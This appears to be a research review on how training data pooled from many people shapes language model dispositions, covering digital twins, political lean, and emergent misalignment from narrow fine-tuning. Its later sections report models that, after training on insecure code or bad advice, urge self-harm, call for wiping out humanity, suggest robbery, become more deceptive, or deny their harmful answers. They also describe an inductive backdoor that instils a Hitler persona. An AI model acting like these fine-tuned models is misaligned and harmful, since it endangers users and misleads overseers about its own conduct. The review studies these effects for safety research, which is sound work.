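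Barmettler then asked eight leading models to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the government's summary of each proposal. Most now sided more with Die Mitte and the FDP, a centre-right party, than with the left. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referendums. The referendums required a yes or no, whereas the questionnaire offered four answers, which may account for some of the change. But if a model's politics can shift this much between two tests, "left-leaning" describes its questionnaire answers better than it describes a stable disposition.

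GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 97.9% of the referendums. This figure may reflect memorised results rather than agreement with the Swiss public, since many of the votes took place years ago.

Two models rarely voted yes, a pattern that a left–right scale would miss. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where it was the conservative one. It has no clear lean to either side because it rejected nearly everything, but its resistance to change looks extreme.

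The sources disagree about where the left-leaning answers come from. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found them in every model it tested and gives the training data as the likely cause, since models from different developers learn from similar text. Barmettler instead cites Faulborn and colleagues (2025), who found that base models start near the centre and that instruction tuning moves them left. Comparing the same model before and after a stage of training gives better evidence than finding similarities between finished models, which may share post-training methods as well as data. The pooled data could still matter, because post-training might bring out a lean that was already there.

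### Moral judgement

On some moral questions, the models' centre is at one end of the scale. The World Values Survey asks people to rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei's survey-trained model predicted 1 for all 1,544 people in the test, and so did GPT-4o. The most common human answer was also 1, but the average was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria.

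This is a badly wrong prediction about Kenyans. It may still be a reassuring sign of the model's own disposition, since it suggests that training can make a model reject cruelty more consistently than people do. But the evidence is weak, because the models were supposed to predict other people's answers, not give their own advice.

How developers combine people's moral judgements also affects the result. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate chatbot answers for toxicity and other qualities, then fine-tuned models on the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing the ratings with the majority's verdict. Pooling made the model milder here because it preserved the objections of the minority who found an answer offensive, which a majority vote discards.

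### One disposition in many copies

None of these studies provides much evidence about rare dangers, since a narrower spread doesn't necessarily make them rarer. But the finding that a model's answers are uniform is relevant to how those dangers are distributed.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of a bad disposition. They might be 1,000 people, or 1,000 separately trained models, whose dispositions are independent. Or a company might train one model, with a 1% chance that its disposition is bad, and run 1,000 copies of it.

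| | 1,000 independent agents | 1,000 copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number with the bad disposition | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none has it | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that 20 or more have it | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 have it | practically zero | 1% |

The expected number of bad agents is the same in both groups, but the risks are very different. Independent agents will almost certainly include a few bad ones, whom the rest can try to stop, while the copies are either all good or all bad. The copies are worse if the harm requires many agents to cooperate, as seizing power probably would. If ten bad agents can do as much damage as 1,000, for example by releasing a dangerous virus, the copies are much safer.

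Copies are also easier to test. A developer who finds a bad disposition in one copy has found it in all of them, whereas 1,000 independent agents would need 1,000 tests. But a test that misses the problem in one copy will probably miss it in the rest.

Using several companies' models helps only if their faults are independent. If ten models each had an independent 1% chance of being bad, and there were 100 copies of each, there would be a 90% chance of no bad agents, a 9% chance of exactly 100, and almost no chance that all 1,000 were bad. But the ten models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' comparison mostly gave the same advice, so models from different companies may well share some of their faults.

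The example also assumes that a copy's disposition is the same in every conversation. If context determines which character a model adopts, copies given different prompts can behave differently. A bad character that appeared in 1% of conversations would show up in about ten of 1,000 copies at any time, much as it would among independent people. The copies would turn bad together only if they all met the same trigger, such as an instruction the company added to every conversation.

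## What happens when a model learns from one person's data

If context determines which character a model adopts, giving the model one person's data should make it act like that person. But it might instead exaggerate that person's traits, or show them only weakly and stay closer to how most people behave. If models always showed the traits weakly, a cruel person's data would be less dangerous than it sounds, because the model would end up less cruel than that person.

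Developers can put one person's data in the prompt, which affects a single conversation, or fine-tune the model on it, which affects every later conversation. Most studies of digital twins use prompts, and there is much less evidence about fine-tuning on one person's data.

### Copies made with a prompt

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, later published in *Science Advances*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest tests of digital twins. They worked with 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. For each person, the researchers put all the questions and answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1 and had the model take new studies as that person. The participants took the same studies themselves. The 19 studies, all preregistered, measured 164 outcomes,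 such as willingness to share a news story or apply for a job.

The researchers also tried giving GPT-4.1 only 14 demographic facts about each person, or nothing. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the model distinguished people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones.

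| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of a person's answers barely improved the model's accuracy. They helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help.

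Peng and colleagues interpret this in Bayesian terms. The model starts with a prior, roughly what it would answer for anybody, and the personal data should move its answers towards the individual's. They think the prior keeps too much weight. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175) than to those of the people they were meant to copy (0.252).

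Peng and colleagues call GPT-4.1 the "base" model, but it is a finished chatbot, so its prior includes the effects of post-training. The twins therefore fell back towards the Assistant, which may be quite different from the average writer in the pretraining text. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) gives an example. In a scenario about vaccination, roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but twins built on five different models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Pooling many people's data would not by itself lower the refusal rate from 45% to 0.2%.

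The prior is also only part of the explanation, because the twins' answers did move away from it, though often in the wrong direction. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed the same twins and found a typical dispersion ratio of 0.63. Some narrowing is sensible, as with Ziaei's simulated survey respondents. If guesses correlate at 0.2 with the truth, a ratio of 0.2 gives the smallest squared errors. By that standard, the twins' answers varied about three times as much as their accuracy justified.

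### Caricatures of a group

Some of the misplaced variation comes from stereotyping. Peng and colleagues found that the full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only versions (an average gap of 0.132) than to anything else in the comparison. Even with 500 of a person's answers, the model still relied heavily on stereotypes about that person's demographic group.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how strong this effect is. They gave two models profiles of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile included the person's country and personal values, and the models answered 15 questions about attitudes as that person. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers the profiles could predict. Their figures imply the following split, with the variance (the square of the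 standard deviation) of people's answers set to 1.

| | Variance the profile predicts | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

People with the same profile disagree about most things. The models removed most of that disagreement and exaggerated the differences between profiles. These two errors nearly cancel in Gemini's total, which corresponds to a dispersion ratio of about 0.94, so the model would look almost perfect if someone checked only the overall spread between people. Asking the models again did not restore the individual differences, since their repeated answers varied only 12% as much as the answers of people with the same profile.

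The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for each profile, but at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the average for their own profile, so the models' answers were more typical of each profile than real people's answers were.

This can make a twin more extreme than its original, even when twins as a group vary less than people. People are inconsistent, so someone with strict views on authority may be relaxed about immigration or distrust the police. Suchecki and Florès estimate that people's answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, compared with about five for the models. If a model inferred from a few answers that someone was authoritarian, and then gave the typical authoritarian answer to everything else, it would be more consistently authoritarian than the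 person.

### Whether the information was there

People's inconsistency in answering questions explains less than half of what their digital twins fail to predict. Ahn and colleagues measured this inconsistency in 2,058 people who had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving each person's deviation from the average. About 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable over time, and the rest was noise. Digital twins of the same people predicted 5.3% of the variance, so most of the variance they missed was stable.

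A model that ignores the individual can still be fairly accurate. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, predicting the average human answer to each question for everyone would have scored 76.9 out of 100 for accuracy, slightly better than the best twins' 75.8.

Most of the stable differences were also specific to particular questions. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. Of the 61 percentage points, 55 were question-specific, and 6 came from a person's general tendency to give high or low answers. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the question-specific part, while the twins recovered about 10%.

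The models did not use all the information in the data. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the records from which the twins were built. In the 19 studies, the regression predicted 9.0% of the variance in deviations, compared with 4.4% for the twins. In the repeated survey, it predicted 15.4%, compared with 5.3%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions, but it still missed most of the stable differences. Personality scores and cognitive test results are weak predictors of many of a person's particular opinions.

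So it was partly reasonable for the twins' answers to move back toward the average. The shrinkage formula assumes that every observation measures the same trait. Five hundred answers about other things may be only as informative as a few answers about the trait in question. Zhang and Ma found that data selected for its relevance to personality predicted people's personality answers nearly as well as all the available data, and occasionally better.

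### People with unusually high or low traits

Average accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on extreme people, because most people are not extreme. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) examined extreme people separately in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had the models answer, as that person, a 60-question test of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

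The posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate. The models did better for people who scored near the middle on a trait. For people with very low or very high scores, the models' answers often stayed close to the middle, or were accurate at one end and inaccurate at the other. Doing well at one end is weak evidence of insight, since a model that rates everybody as highly agreeable will be right about highly agreeable people.

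Longer extracts from the posts did not reliably reduce the errors, although the shrinkage formula predicts that they should if they contain evidence about the trait. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models people's actual trait scores instead of their posts, GPT-4 could portray those traits fairly consistently, especially extraversion and neuroticism. It could express an extreme trait when told about it, but often failed to infer one from posts.

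GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may infer more from the same posts. But Peng and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1 suggest something similar, since those twins were most accurate for people with moderate political views.

Zhang and Ma report that in every task, their twins tended to guess too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Any inaccurate guesser would produce this pattern, even one who picks answers at random, so it does not show that the models were drawn to the middle.

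Both of the main views can explain these results. If pooling moderates dispositions, the posts contained too little information to move the model from the average. If context selects among characters, holiday photos and birthday wishes are poor evidence of an extreme one. A Llama model did switch to psychopathic answers in the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, but every example in its prompt was direct evidence of psychopathy. A prompt full of examples of a person's cruelty might make a chatbot cruel, but that person's ordinary messages probably would not.

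### Changing the parameters

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but they trained a single model on many participants, with one training example for each, so the fine-tuning did not test learning from one person. Each example showed the whole questionnaire with the answers hidden, then with that participant's answers filled in. The fine-tuned model then received an individual's data in its prompt, as before.

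Ahn and colleagues found that this training raised the twins' typical dispersion ratio from 0.63 to 0.93, but the model became worse at capturing individuals. The question-specific part of people's deviations that it recovered fell from 4.31% to 1.71% of the total variance. For a smaller model, fine-tuned on 500 people, that share fell from 5.67% to 0.52%.

The form of the training examples may explain this. Because all the answers were hidden at the start, the model had to generate a plausible person's answers and keep them consistent with one another. That is good practice for producing a varied population, but not for imitating a particular person. Assigning each real person's answers to someone else would have a similar effect, since the spread of answers would be perfect but none would be matched to the right individual.

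In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model on everyone's survey answers. They then made a small, separate adjustment to its parameters for each person, using only 20 to 40 of that person's answers, and tested the result on the person's other answers. With a Llama model, this beat the best purely pooled method on all five sets of survey questions, by 0.6 to 6.1 percentage points. With a Mistral model, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the pooled method on four sets and 10 points lower on the fifth.

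*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) also reports mostly small gains. Training on individual users' records raised film-tagging accuracy from 36% to 49% over all queries, but by only 3 points for the average user, so heavy users account for most of the gain. On the two other tasks with many queries per user, training gained less than one point.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked people to judge models trained on their ratings. The ratings came from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who had scored chatbot answers. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on all the ratings together, and another on the same ratings plus a short learned code for each person, so that it could adapt to each user. Two years later, 530 of the raters talked to both copies, the original model, and a version with a description of the user in its prompt, without knowing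 which was which.

| Version | Share of first answers that users liked best |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a personal code | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

After whole conversations, users rated the personal version only about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than the pooled one. Most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like. The personal version had also learned from everyone's ratings, so it did not learn from one person's data alone.

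Pooling did not make the fine-tuned models moderate in every trait. On scales from 1 to 10, they scored about 0.5 points higher than the other models for flattery and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend. Users rewarded both traits. Kirk and colleagues scored the two fine-tuned models together, so it is unclear whether the personal version flattered more.

### Equal shares of the same pool

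None of these studies tests whether learning from one person produces more extreme dispositions than learning from many. The most direct test would be to train one model on text by, say, a hundred people, train a separate model on each person's text, and then measure a trait such as callousness in every model. Models trained on little data may differ by chance, so researchers would also need to train models on random samples of everybody's text, each as small as one person's share.

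No published study appears to have tested how learning from one person's data affects a model's dispositions, although research on personalised models is growing quickly and an obscure example may exist. The nearest equivalent concerns taste in app design. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers compare the same 600 pairs of screens. They trained one model to score designs using 360 of one designer's judgements, and another of the same kind using 7,200 judgements from all 20 designers. The model that learned from one designer predicted that designer's choices better, despite having a twentieth of the data.

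The designers agreed on only 62% of pairs, when coin flips would give 50%. They also differed in how strongly they expressed preferences. One designer called a screen "much better" than the other in 0.2% of comparisons and another designer did so in 94%, while the average was 24%. A model trained only on the second designer's judgements would presumably learn that nearly every difference is large, and a model trained on all the designers' judgements would learn something in between. The averaging view predicts this, in a case where one person's data includes many direct examples of the trait. But the model only predicts judgements of app screens, which is very different from having a character.

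### When the model already knows the person

In a few experiments, training on a small amount of harmless material greatly changed a model's character. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. No single fact was harmful or enough to identify him, but the model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

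Style can have a similar but milder effect. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. Almost all the rewrites were politically neutral, and more of the rest leaned left than right. After fine-tuning on the rewrites, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic views and attitudes to authority. The effect was smaller but still present when half of the excerpts were left in their original wording.

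A chatbot wrote those excerpts, so they reflect how it portrays Trump. Models can sometimes pass traits to related models through patterns in text that looks unrelated to the trait, and a reader of the experiment asked whether that had happened here. Repeating the experiment with an unrelated model would help settle the question. The experiment also did not compare the trained model's answers with Trump's own, so it does not show whether the model was more or less extreme than he is.

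Training on the preferences of ordinary groups seems to affect a model much less. Another team trained four copies of a very small Qwen model on ratings that Kirk and colleagues later used, but only those from conversations on neutral subjects. Each copy learned from raters in one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico), with about 600 pairs of answers per country. The team compared the models' opinions with national surveys. No model was reliably closer to its own country's opinions than to the other countries'. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean and Mexican opinion, and the British model matched Chileans slightly better than the Chilean model did. A larger model trained on more data might have learned more of the raters' opinions, so this is only weak evidence that training on neutral preferences never transfers opinions.

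The important difference is probably what the pretraining text contains about the person. Suppose a model starts with odds of one in a billion that the speaker is Hitler, and that each fact fits him but only a third of other people. If the facts are independent, 19 of them make the odds about even, and 30 raise them to about 200,000 to 1. The model can then draw on everything else it has learned about Hitler, including his cruelty, which was not in any of the 90 facts.

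The Ohio woman's 500 answers identify her just as precisely, since nobody else would give the same set. But the pretraining text presumably contains little or nothing about her, so the model fills in the rest from people who resemble her, which produces a stereotype. In both cases the model moves to the nearest character it learned in pretraining. For Hitler, that character is the man himself, or at least the man as writers have described him.

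This explanation still needs a proper test, because the two kinds of experiment also differ in how the model received the data. The digital twin studies mostly put the data in a prompt and asked the model to play somebody else. The experiments on Hitler and Trump trained the model on the data, and under the persona selection account such training is evidence about who the Assistant is. Fine-tuning a model on 90 equally specific facts about an unknown person would show how much of the effect depends on fame.

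If the explanation is right, training on the letters of an unknown cruel man would have an effect somewhere between these cases. The letters would be the model's only data about him, but its earlier training data describes many men like him. Letters mostly about the weather would probably leave the model close to its default character, while letters full of threats might make it behave like a typical violent man, perhaps more consistently violent than the man who wrote them.

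## What narrow harmful data does to a model's character

In the best-known experiment on narrow harmful data, the training examples contained no threats or insults, yet the trained model sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with many models and datasets. These studies are the best evidence on whether narrow data makes a model's dispositions more extreme, more variable, or both.

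### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asks for ordinary help with a Python program, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that it doesn't mention. The researchers deleted all comments from the code and searched it for security-related words, so that nothing in the text would indicate bad intentions.

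The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Eight main questions covered topics such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly and what to do when bored. They also asked 48 other questions they had chosen in advance. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick cash, or called for wiping out humanity. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

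GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight main questions and 6% of the time on the other 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is probably the fairer figure.

A person who gave misaligned answers to 6% of questions would still be far more malicious than most people. But the other 94% of answers did not count as misaligned, and a person who hated humanity would presumably give misaligned answers more consistently.

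Betley and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out what caused the change.

| What the model learned from | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, supplied without warning | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| The same insecure code, requested for a harmless purpose | No |
| Examples of obeying harmful requests | No, though the model then obeys such requests |
| Number sequences with sinister associations | Yes |
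| Ordinary number sequences | No |
| Insecure code in the prompt, with no fine-tuning | No |

The fourth row is evidence against an objection that one of *Nature*'s referees pressed hard. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests, so the referee thought it unsurprising that a narrow dataset could switch off refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. The reply is convincing because the model that had only learned to obey behaved very differently.

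The effect does not require post-training either. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, and had it fill in a web page's reply to a bored visitor. One of its replies was "go hurt yourself". The hostile character must therefore have been available after pretraining alone.

The effect varied widely between models. A referee noted that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the 48 questions about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues then added GPT-4.1, which was much worse than GPT-4o. In later work by Chua and colleagues, insecure code made GPT-4.1 misaligned 48% of the time and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, 0% of the time.

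### Bad advice works better than bad code

Training models on insecure code is an awkward way to study their character, because they then tend to answer unrelated questions with more code. Of the original open models, the worst affected was a Qwen model specialised for coding. It gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time, so a reader might reasonably suspect that it is just broken.

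Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, used new datasets to remove this doubt. Each example pairs a harmless question with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or a recommendation to try a dangerous sport. Models trained on this data reached misalignment rates of up to 40%, and more than 95% of their answers were coherent. The subject makes little difference. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8% for models trained on the medical advice, 34.5% for the financial advice and 27.3% for the sports advice, on 168 questions outside the training subjects.

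Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran a larger test at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, to a similar degree, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when a user needed cash, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

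Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. This is a little surprising, since the obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. Part of the reason may be that models trained on them gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also produced the same effect without showing a model any bad advice. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information about how to misbehave than 6,000 written examples do. The model still became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. The simplest explanation is that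 the model already had such a character and the reward made it more likely to appear.

Prompts can have a similar effect when the evidence is direct enough. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Afonin and colleagues in which examples of bad medical or security advice in a prompt, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers 2–17% of the time, while insecure code produced none.

### The villain inside the network

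Wang and colleagues looked for the character directly in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They picked the thousand of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, then artificially raised each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would misbehave.

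Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The researchers named the strongest "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it made the original model talk like a comic-book villain, and lowering it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the fields the researchers examined. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

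These features came from an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data, so the result fits the view that a model trained on many people's writing keeps the extreme dispositions in it and context selects among them. Here fine-tuning acted as the context, bringing out a villainous character that the model had learned from mostly decent writing.

Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming harmful in general, if developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model becomes harmful in general. They also found that general harmfulness fits the training data better than the narrow kind, holds up better when the model is randomly disturbed, and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

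In an invented example, a model starts with a 0.7% chance of giving a harmful medical answer, a log-odds of −5. Each unit of change towards "harmful to everyone" adds 4 to the log-odds, while each unit towards "harmful about medicine only" adds 3. After two units, the general change raises the chance of a harmful answer to 95%, and the narrow change raises it to 73%. Training rewards the general change more because it fits the medical examples better for the same amount of change, and nothing in those examples penalises the model for being cruel about anything else.

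Pooling would then be part of the cause. The general solution is presumably easy to learn because the pooled data includes so many characters who are bad in every way that the model already has a compact representation of them. The data includes far fewer people who are reckless about medicine but considerate about everything else.

Training can take a while to reach the general solution. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning on insecure code. Among the models that became misaligned, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the coding task on average. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39% of the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) generally found more misalignment in models that fitted their training data better. They also tried different schedules for the size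 of the training steps, hoping one would lead to a narrower solution, but none made a meaningful difference.

### How much the answers of one model vary

Researchers have mostly found some very bad answers among many normal ones, as selection predicts, and not a slight worsening of every answer.

Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it wrote about tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life, an answer too extreme to come from a mild shift in vengefulness.

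The same model can also give both harmless and harmful answers to the same question. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model separately on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version 350 questions. When they asked each question ten times and kept only the worst answer, 65% to 97% of those answers were harmful, depending on the data. The share was lower for every version when they asked each question only once. A model that answered each question harmfully one time in five would give at least one harmful answer in ten tries 89% of the time, so these high figures could come from models that usually answer harmlessly.

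Part of the extra variation seems to come from damage to the model. Costa and Vicente got extreme questionnaire answers from GPT-4o when it played different people, and such answers also appeared in three other model families. The differences between the characters' average answers grew by 70% on average, while each character became much less consistent. The measured drop in consistency implies that one character's repeated answers varied roughly four times as much as before, compared with about two and a half times after training on secure code.

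Unstable answers also changed more after fine-tuning on insecure code, often by two or more points on the scale from 0 to 5, while most changed by only one point after secure code. When GPT-4o answered the same question more than once as the same character, its answers were at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

Costa and Vicente also gave the models a general knowledge test and found no clear loss of accuracy. GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table without error, so it had not simply forgotten how to follow instructions. In one large Qwen model, the internal activity for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer dimensions after training on insecure code than before, most clearly in the final layers. This supports their idea that harmful training weakens the model's ability to keep characters distinct.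 However, they trained only one model per condition for this measurement, so chance may have contributed to the result.

Training a single model on narrow harmful data makes some of its answers far more extreme and makes the model less predictable from one answer to the next.

### How much separately trained models vary

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the effect of the seed by training 12 open models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. They scored 240 sentence completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the additional loss of alignment caused by insecure code in the five models where the effect was statistically significant for at least one seed.

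| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base version | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B, base version | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Someone who trained Llama-3.1-70B only once could have concluded, depending on the seed, either that insecure code corrupts it or that there was no clear effect. The second seed had the larger effect in all five models, by a factor of 1.2 to 3. If each seed put the training examples in the same order for every model, the order might explain this pattern. But the same seed would have the larger effect in all five models by chance about one time in 16, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

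Training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models, making it a more reliable cause of misalignment than training on insecure code. Stronger evidence of harm therefore seems to make the outcome depend less on chance, as one would expect if fine-tuning works by accumulating evidence about a character. Two seeds per model are far too few to estimate how often training produces an exceptionally bad model.

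Differences between models are larger than differences between random seeds. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using questions outside the training subject. They report each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase in that misbehaviour. If a model deceived users in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards, the change would be 17 points out of a possible 40, or 0.425.

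| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Flattery | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The same data badly corrupted one model and barely changed another. Gemma-4-31B became considerably more deceptive but hardly worse in any other way, so it is hard to describe the change as a switch to a generally villainous character. The two newest models were the least affected, but among the other six, newer models were not consistently less affected.

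The models at both ends of the ranking may be there for technical reasons. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have changed it less. Domingues and colleagues also used only one random seed for each combination of model and dataset.

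Narrow harmful data may damage bigger models more. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the damage from insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size. These results are compatible because the first correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the second study had 70 billion.

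### Different data, different characters

Emergent misalignment produces different characters in different models. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the eight original questions and found that 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

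Those eight questions can also miss a change altogether. Training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 on the scale in the table, but the misalignment rate on these questions, averaged over the eight open models, was 0.00.

The models also differed in how they described themselves. Weckauff and colleagues showed each of their six models descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the well-behaved one every time. Yet the models trained on bad legal or security advice gave harmful answers at least as readily as the first three.

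Weckauff and colleagues then showed each model one of its own earlier answers beside an invented alternative, and asked which it was more likely to have written. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

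The persona selection account fits a malicious character who admits it well. It could also fit a character who does harm while claiming to be harmless, since many villains in the pool are hypocrites. But the account is weaker for fitting both, because it did not predict which datasets would produce hypocrites. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen harmful behaviour without strengthening whatever controls self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that harmful behaviour and self-description corresponded to nearly independent directions in the models' internal activity.

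### How much of this is specific to harmful data

Some misalignment appears after training on data that are merely odd. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and, separately, on jokey answers about excrement. The model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after the art training and 4.5% of the time after the excrement training. These rates are close to GPT-4o's 6% after training on insecure code, although the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

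Gupta and colleagues take this as a warning that any unusual data can erode a model's safety training, even without a malicious character. Selection could also explain the result, if people who answer every question with toilet humour tend to be less considerate in other ways. That explanation fits unpopular taste in art less well.

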